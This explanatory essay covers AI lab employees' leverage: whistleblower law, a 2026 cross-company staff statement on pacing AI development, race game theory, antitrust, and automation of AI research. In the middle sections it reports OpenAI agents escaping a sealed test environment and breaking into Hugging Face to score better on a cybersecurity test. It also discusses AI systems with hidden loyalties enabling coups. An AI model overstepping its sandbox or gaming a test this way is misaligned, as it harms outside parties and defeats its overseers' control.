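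OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company had earlier given him a warning for sending the board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information, not for his security concerns. The Senate bill covers security flaws that could allow theft, so it would probably have protected the memo, but a court would still have had to decide why he was dismissed.

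Nobody yet knows how often staff use SB 53. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must report every year on employees' disclosures. These reports could show whether staff are using the law, but they may reveal little about the dangers reported, because the information must be anonymous and aggregated.

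## Can open letters from AI company staff slow the race between the companies?

Whistleblower laws protect someone who reports a danger inside one company. They do little about a danger caused by a race between companies, since each company may be following its own safety rules. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

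### What the statement asks for

The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems designing, training and testing new AI systems. Capabilities could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. Society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow them all down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

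The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Several news reports got this wrong, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Deseret News said the signatories wanted companies to slow development until people could be sure of controlling the models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to signatories, says in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that many of them didn't want a pause. The narrower request let people who disagree about slowing down sign the same text. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

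A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

### Who signed

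By 12 August the number of signatures had risen from 1,134 to 1,376. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About 24 per cent of the 1,134 signatories (267) were anonymous.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised the Right to Warn letter in 2024, signed this one. So did Sofia Liguori, who still worked at Google DeepMind at the time.

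On the first evening, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic had signed (546 of 5,567), 3.3 per cent at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9 per cent at Google (199 of 10,219), according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, which relies on people to keep their own profiles up to date. The Google figure is the least reliable, because Google has far more than 10,219 employees. That number seems to cover mainly DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as a security officer in its cloud division. The 199 signatories would be about 0.1 per cent of everyone at Google's parent company.

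Even accurate figures for the share of staff who signed would not show what most staff think. People who signed are probably more worried than their colleagues, and people who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid or not heard about the statement in time. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known researchers signed. The list is therefore good evidence that many senior people at competing companies are worried. It is a much weaker show of force than the OpenAI letter of 2023, which 97 per cent of the company's staff signed.

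### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In this invented example, two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second how good it is for B, considering both profit and safety.

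| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A is better off racing whatever company B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. B faces the same choice, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down.

If these numbers are right, a letter can't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down. But a company's leaders may value winning less if they think the winner could lose control of its AI. Suppose racing ahead alone is worth only 2 to them instead of 4. Each company would then rather slow down, as long as it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the main obstacle to slowing down is each company's doubt that the other will.

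Say A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to A, on average, while racing is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, so A races. If A learns something that raises its estimate to 60 per cent, slowing down is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so A slows down, even though B has promised nothing and A has only become more confident about what B wants.

A letter can provide that confidence. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Before July, a researcher at OpenAI might have guessed that people at Anthropic and Google had the same worries. Now the researcher can read the names of those who signed, and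 the signers know that people at competing companies can read them too.

Staff cannot use a letter to check whether a company has slowed down, or to punish one that hasn't. In the first game, racing always gains a company one point, so companies would keep a deal only if they expected to lose more than one point in penalties for breaking it. The penalty would have to be more than one point if inspectors caught every violation, more than two if they caught half, and more than ten if they caught a tenth. Inspectors could probably find a data centre that is training a huge new model, but they would have more trouble noticing a company quietly letting its AI systems run more of its research.

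*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, illustrates how much a working agreement has to specify. Under its scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers are told, so that they can pause too. Somebody has to choose the tests, decide what counts as failing and say when work may resume. The July signatories left all of this to the international effort they called for.

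The race also has more than two players. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The signatories addressed this by asking for an international effort. But American leaders can't learn what Chinese developers would do from a list of people at American companies, and that is the information they most lack.

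### Staff and management on the same side

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so staff at those two companies were mostly lobbying alongside their managers. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement came out, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

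At Meta, by contrast, signatories were publicly disagreeing with their boss, which may be why some of them stayed anonymous. On the day Zhao signed, his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would betray American values.

The statement made no demands on employers, so the companies gave up very little by accepting it. That helps to explain why it attracted so many executives and why it put so little pressure on them. One of Mowshowitz's readers commented that open letters from staff work when they press management, as the letter from OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and doubted that this one would persuade the government. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who helped to build nuclear weapons and later opposed them, but had little political influence.

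The statement may still give staff some leverage over their employers later. Managers who have said in public that the world may need to slow down will find it awkward to dismiss an employee's worries as extreme. Anyone planning a tougher campaign can also use the list of signatories to see who might join. Alex Turner had to work this out by messaging colleagues one at a time. But the signatories did not say what they would do if the government ignored them. A pledge to stop working on automated research under certain conditions would have put far more pressure on the companies, though surely many fewer people would have signed it.

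### Objections

#### Too weak

Nate Soares welcomed the statement but thought it played down the danger. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to kill everyone. The signatories begin by saying that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the signatories want time for, would help against AI that could improve itself. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research got out of control.

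Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was softer than the situation called for, but replied that many people would not have signed the statement if it had said "stop". He is probably right, since some of the people who signed said they opposed stopping. A statement with fewer names would have been less useful for showing competitors how widely people shared the worry.

Soares has a good point about candour, though. In a comment published with the statement, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building these systems without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Evan Hubinger, another signatory, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, later put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. A government official who read only the statement itself would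 not have learned that any signatory held such views.

#### Self-interested

Trent regards talk of pacing as a way for Anthropic to protect its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to a later essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could suit whichever company is ahead, especially if the rules were expensive for new competitors to follow.

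O'Callahan (2026), one of the Google signatories, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. This is believable, and the anonymous signatories had no obvious reason to sign unless they meant it. But sincere people can still support a policy that benefits their employer, and many of the signatories own shares in theirs. The better safeguard is for people outside the industry to design the tools, which Karpf would also prefer.

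Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained that worried executives could just stop. The prisoner's dilemma partly answers this, because a company that stops alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. But a company doesn't have that excuse for avoiding steps that would slow it down less, such as letting outsiders inspect its safety work. Schulman wrote that he wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

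#### Too much state control

Amodei suggested an agency like the US aviation regulator, with the power to test AI models and halt dangerous releases. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, called this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries have thrived under safety regulation.

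A more serious worry is that a government might misuse the power to slow AI development. Trump's administration tried to shut Anthropic out of government work after a political dispute in February. In June it used export controls to make the company suspend its newest models for several weeks, and Nolan reports that the administration had published few rules for such decisions. Officials could use the power to slow AI against a company they disliked and spare one they favoured. Supporters can reply that the government already has such powers, and that an international system with published rules and outside inspectors would be harder to abuse than decisions made case by case. How hard it would be to abuse depends on details that the statement left open.

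### What followed

One clear effect of the statement was a long report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that examined its claims one by one. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The statement lacked this kind of detail, but a think tank's recommendation does not bind anyone.

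#### The companies

OpenAI paused training twice, both times because of a security failure. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the first pause, and the second came in September after OpenAI's agents again escaped from a test environment. OpenAI would very likely have paused both times without the statement.

The statement may have had more influence on what the companies' leaders said in September. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which borrowed the statement's central phrase and linked to its website. The essay went well beyond the July text, because Amodei now wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improved their models. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits,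 and their governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expressed support the same day, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He did not say that his staff had persuaded him. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, may also have influenced him. Coxon resigned days before the essay appeared and warned that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. The July statement probably made it easier for Altman and Hassabis to agree in public within hours, since they already knew that many of their senior researchers would approve. It does not explain Musk's support, because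 no one from his company was among the prominent signatories. Anthropic's leaders had also been moving in this direction since at least June, so the statement does not deserve most of the credit.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. It also proposes laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

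#### The government

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on Fox News that companies worried about their own technology could simply stop building it and did not need anyone to force them, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported. Sacks had already given the companies similar advice. Congress was divided and inactive, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

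Kratsios's advice is hard to reconcile with the administration's wish to stay ahead of China, because a company that followed it would give up part of America's lead. It also doesn't address the reason the signatories gave for approaching the government.

The administration did take some steps that autumn. Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control. During a Chinese state visit in September, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says encouraged other companies to bring in evaluators as Anthropic had. The hotline is the closest thing so far to the international effort the signatories wanted, but it helps governments deal with accidents and doesn't let them limit the pace of research or check whether anyone has slowed down. The summer's break-ins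 also gave both governments a separate reason to want a hotline, and no public evidence links it to the July statement.

The government may also struggle to provide inspectors everyone trusts. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the federal centre for AI safety, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. Companies are less likely to open their research to inspectors who answer to politicians, and the Chinese government is even less likely to do so.

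### The antitrust obstacle

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they backed Amodei's plan, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. The complaint treats the July statement, which was meant to show that competitors shared a worry, as an early stage of the coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

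It is weak evidence, because American law lets competitors lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, as the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961). The July signatories addressed their request to the government. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation, or to each company slowing down on its own. The September exchange is riskier for the companies, because their leaders were also responding to each other. But praising a rival's essay doesn't necessarily mean promising to do what it proposes, and the plaintiffs would have to show an agreement.

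Antitrust law might prohibit a firm agreement between the companies even if they made it for the sake of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. A promise between AI companies to slow down, with penalties for breaking it, would solve the prisoner's dilemma, but it is also the kind of agreement a court would be most likely to strike down.

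Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman thought the companies could start work without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. His suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop their products could easily end up discussing prices too. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid this risk, because the companies would not need to agree on anything among themselves.

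Without such a law or a waiver, staff have the clearest legal path when they ask their own employer to act alone, because a company can let in outside evaluators, or publish the conditions under which it would pause, without agreeing anything with its competitors. Employees at Google and Meta could already demand both. This would be a smaller request than an international effort to pace AI, but their own managers would have to respond to it.

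## Will workers keep their leverage as AI does more of their work?

The AI researchers who asked governments for "the option to buy time" thought their companies might soon automate AI research. That could also weaken the researchers' leverage, because most of the leverage described so far came from workers being hard to replace. Hollywood's studios, for example, settled in 2023 partly because no AI system could write and perform a television series for them.

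### What replacement does to a strike

In the invented example of the film studio, a 20-week strike cost the studio $200 million, and the writers' AI terms would have cost it $120 million. Suppose that by the next negotiation AI can keep half of production running. The same strike would then cost the studio $100 million, so it would refuse the terms. AI can change the outcome without replacing most of the writers, because a strike costs the studio less than the terms once AI can keep more than 40 per cent of production running.

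Better AI also makes it more expensive for employers to accept workers' terms. A studio gives up little by agreeing to limit its use of software that writes bad scripts, but much more if the scripts are good. If the cost of accepting the terms rose to $200 million, the ratio would fall to 0.5.

American air traffic controllers lost a strike in roughly this way in 1981, without any AI. About 13,000 walked out, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work kept around half of flights going at first. The strike was illegal, which helped the government. But even though controllers take years to train, they lost because the airlines could manage with half their flights for long enough.

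The studio's writers would do better if audiences disliked shows made by AI. If those shows earned only 40 per cent as much as usual, the half of production that kept running would save the studio $40 million instead of $100 million, and the strike would cost it $160 million.

Or AI might do 80 per cent of the work on a series while nobody can finish an episode without the remaining writers. A strike by them would still stop production. If AI had also made the studio more productive, so that a lost week cost it $15 million, they would have more leverage than the whole writing staff had before. They could also hold out longer, because a strike fund that supports 1,000 people for 10 weeks can support 200 people for 50. But the studio could look for strikebreakers among the 800 writers it no longer employs.

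| What AI can do | Cost of the strike | Cost of the writers' terms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | $200 million | $120 million | 1.7 |
| Keep half of production running | $100 million | $120 million | 0.8 |
| The same, but giving up AI now costs more | $100 million | $200 million | 0.5 |
| Keep half running, but audiences dislike the result | $160 million | $120 million | 1.3 |
| Most of the work, but nothing gets finished without people | $300 million | $120 million | 2.5 |

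Leverage could therefore rise for years as AI improves, then fall quickly once AI can do the last task that needed a person. Wages might follow a similar path. In a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), wages grow as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, high wages are weak evidence that workers will keep their leverage.

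### Is the power of AI lab staff near its peak?

The journalist Garrison Lovely applied this argument to AI researchers in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* in May 2026. He wrote that they are irreplaceable for now, which is why a few of them can command billion-dollar pay packages. But their employers' main goal is to automate AI research, and he told researchers that if they succeed, "your leverage goes away first, then ours." A company that automated this research could replace its most expensive staff with computer chips.

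Lovely expected full automation to come later than 2026. He thought that until then, staff could influence whether their companies signed military contracts, but could not divert them from automating research. He may have overestimated even their influence over contracts, since Google signed one with the Pentagon despite objections from hundreds of its employees.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist from early 2025, predicted the opposite. It quotes a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Because losing such people could be fatal for an AI lab, the essay urges them to organise and ask for an elected representative on the board. It concludes that their power "will only grow over time" as the technology becomes more powerful. But a more capable model makes a walkout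 more damaging only if the company still needs researchers to build the next one. If the model can do that itself, a walkout does less damage.

#### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much research the company's AI agents do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers gave the agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of them without anyone stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

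The 46 per cent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could do 46 per cent of its research during a walkout. Somebody also has to notice which tasks the agents got wrong. Failures add up too. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and the agents had one attempt at each with a 46 per cent chance of success, they would finish it about 2 per cent of the time. Agents can easily try again, but only if someone or something reliable can tell them that they failed.

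The damage from a walkout would also depend on who walked out. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users). A company might therefore keep an existing training run going without most of the people who monitor it. It would have more trouble replacing the engineers who keep a product like ChatGPT working, and customers would notice their absence sooner.

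People also still supply most of the judgement. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research sense, and they credited humans with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, a recent model. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Managers who would make that trade will worry less about threats to resign, at least from the workers they would give up.

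#### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, says that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The figures warrant some caution because Claude also produced the ratings.

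METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these conclusions. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9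 times depending on the method, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Faster research may have made Anthropic's staff more valuable for now. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, with great uncertainty, that each researcher would have to become about ten times as productive for overall progress to double, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, concluded in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagreed. If an absent researcher's agents also sit idle, the company loses everything the researcher and agents would have done together.

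Cotra's model also implies a limit to this leverage. In the model, researchers' work and computing power for experiments are equally important, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. If half of the researchers left and their colleagues kept the same computers, the rate of discovery would fall by only about 29 per cent. But the model assumes that researchers are interchangeable, and the loss would be larger if the half who left included the few people who decide which experiments to run.

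The evidence from late 2026 fits Lovely's view for some staff and the Brookings view for others. The people who choose research directions and catch the agents' mistakes probably have more leverage than ever. Engineers who carry out other people's plans probably have less than they used to, and they are most of the signers of any large petition. A research strike, in which staff hold back their best work, would also be much less effective if agents kept making routine improvements.

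Nobody knows how long the senior researchers' advantage will last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Those figures cover less than a year, so they support the forecast only weakly. But if Todd is roughly right, the researchers would lose most of their leverage before the end of a dispute that started today and lasted 21 months, which is how long Politico's journalists waited for their employer to withdraw two AI tools.

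### When governments need fewer people

Governments depend on people's work as much as companies do. In March 1920 right-wing officers seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, while millions of workers joined a general strike that stopped trains and cut off power and water. Kapp gave up after four days. He would have had a better chance if software had run the ministries and the power stations.

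Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy and the state serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People can influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and both depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. If AI does these things better than people, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want, and strikes and protests will lose their force. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each company adopts AI to keep up with its competitors and each government does so to keep up with its rivals.

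Redistribution would not necessarily solve the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could live comfortably, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need little from their citizens and often give them little say.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the same comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Economists speak of a resource curse when an oil-rich country neglects its people because its rulers don't need their skills. Drago and Laine expect AI to have this effect on companies and governments everywhere, since neither would gain much from spending on schools or health. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, starting by no longer hiring junior staff. Yale's clerical workers say the university is doing something similar by leaving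 posts empty.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate seizures of power. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials who obey, and their ability to refuse has protected many countries. A leader could do without them by using AI systems loyal only to the leader, or a hidden loyalty that somebody has built into systems the army already uses. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself. The number of people who work at AI companies matters partly because a hidden loyalty is harder to conceal from hundreds of researchers than from ten people and their AI agents.

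A coup of this kind could become possible long before AI takes most jobs, because the plotters would only have to replace soldiers, officials and hackers. The gradual argument, by contrast, depends on AI outperforming people across most of the economy. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress in software might also leave physical work to people for years, in which case electricians who build data centres could have more leverage than programmers.

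#### Votes, laws and ownership

People can have power even when others don't need their work. Pensioners can't strike, but politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Courts can also protect people who have no economic leverage. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures against Anthropic without anyone threatening to stop work. People who own shares or land receive an income, and sometimes a say in decisions, whether or not they have a job.

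The history of oil states is also less gloomy than the comparison suggests. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Other researchers dispute this finding, especially for the years since the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries.

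Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws they barely understood. Votes and court orders also work partly because officials and soldiers would refuse to help a government that ignored them, and AI could remove that protection by replacing them. This seems to give more reason to worry about a coup than about gradual decline in an established democracy, because voters who can see their influence shrinking have years to elect someone who will protect it, but may get no warning of a coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI developers to train their systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and to let outsiders audit those systems for hidden loyalties.

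Ownership mainly protects people who own a lot. The richest tenth of American households hold most of the country's shares, and someone who has only a salary would lose both income and influence if it disappeared.

### What the labour share can show

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, a smaller share of national income should go to pay. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues in 2025 put workers' share at around 60 per cent and said it had been stable for over a century, but their measure also counts some of what self-employed people earn, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

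The new figure shows that employees are getting a smaller share than before, as we would expect if the disempowerment argument were right, but it doesn't show that AI is the reason. The share was already falling in the early 2000s, long before chatbots were widely used, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large companies. The AI spending boom could also lower the share by raising profits, even if no workers lost their jobs to AI.

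Workers' share of national income can fall while their pay rises. If national income grows from $100 to $110 and pay grows from $51 to $54.60, workers earn 7 per cent more, but their share drops from 51 to 49.6 per cent.

The labour share is also a poor measure of workers' leverage. Dockworkers earn a tiny part of national income but can close every port from Maine to Texas. In the model in which wages rise and then collapse, the labour share might look healthy until shortly before the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. To judge bargaining power, it would be more useful to know how long a company could keep operating if its staff stopped work.

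### Turning leverage into rights that last

Workers who expect to lose leverage have a reason to trade it now for something that doesn't depend on it. A pay rise is a poor choice because an employer can stop hiring at the new rate. The main alternatives are contracts, board seats, ownership and laws.

A contract is usually the quickest protection to get, and it binds the employer even if the workers could no longer win the same terms. Hollywood's AI clauses will apply until 2030 however good the software becomes. The unions will then have to negotiate again, with studios that may be able to keep far more of production running during a strike. After an American union contract expires, the employer must generally keep most of its terms in place, but only until talks reach a deadlock.

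Unions can partly protect themselves by writing clauses that keep their value as work is automated. The dockworkers' payment on each ton of container cargo held up as containers reduced the number of dockers, whereas a payment for each hour worked would have shrunk with the workforce. AI staff could similarly ask for commitments that take effect at a certain level of automation. A company might promise, for instance, to give outside evaluators full access to its research once AI leads half of it. A company that thinks this point is far off has little to lose by agreeing early. Somebody independent would have to measure AI's share of the research, since the company could otherwise decide for itself when the promise applied.

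The board seat that the Brookings essay suggests would give staff information that companies rarely put in a contract, such as plans to replace a team, but one director among ten can easily be outvoted. German workers have more say. They elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. At companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, workers elect only a third of the board, and at smaller ones they generally have no right to any seats. A company could therefore end its workers' right to board seats by automating enough jobs. OpenAI's staff had a rare chance to ask for a permanent seat in November 2023, when they could have brought the company down, but they used their leverage to get their chief executive back.

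Shares in an AI company keep paying their owners after their jobs disappear, and many AI researchers already have them. They protect the public much less, because they give their owners a reason to want the company to grow quickly. A fund owned by everyone would spread the benefit. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Residents could vote against the governor, but they couldn't put pressure on him by withholding their work, because the dividend didn't depend on it.

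Laws can cover people who have no union and no shares, and they bind every company at once. They are also the hardest to win, as the PRO Act's failure to become law shows, and a later legislature can repeal them. Some would lose their effect as staff numbers fell. For example, a whistleblower law is of little use if AI agents do the research and only a handful of people see a dangerous result. But a law that lets public inspectors into the labs would still work if no researchers were left to report anything, as long as the government wanted to enforce it.

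Most workers can at best win a contract that lasts several years, and they need voters' support for anything more permanent. Senior AI researchers, unusually, could press their employers today for outside inspection that would continue after they leave, but they would have to do so while the companies still need them to build the next model.
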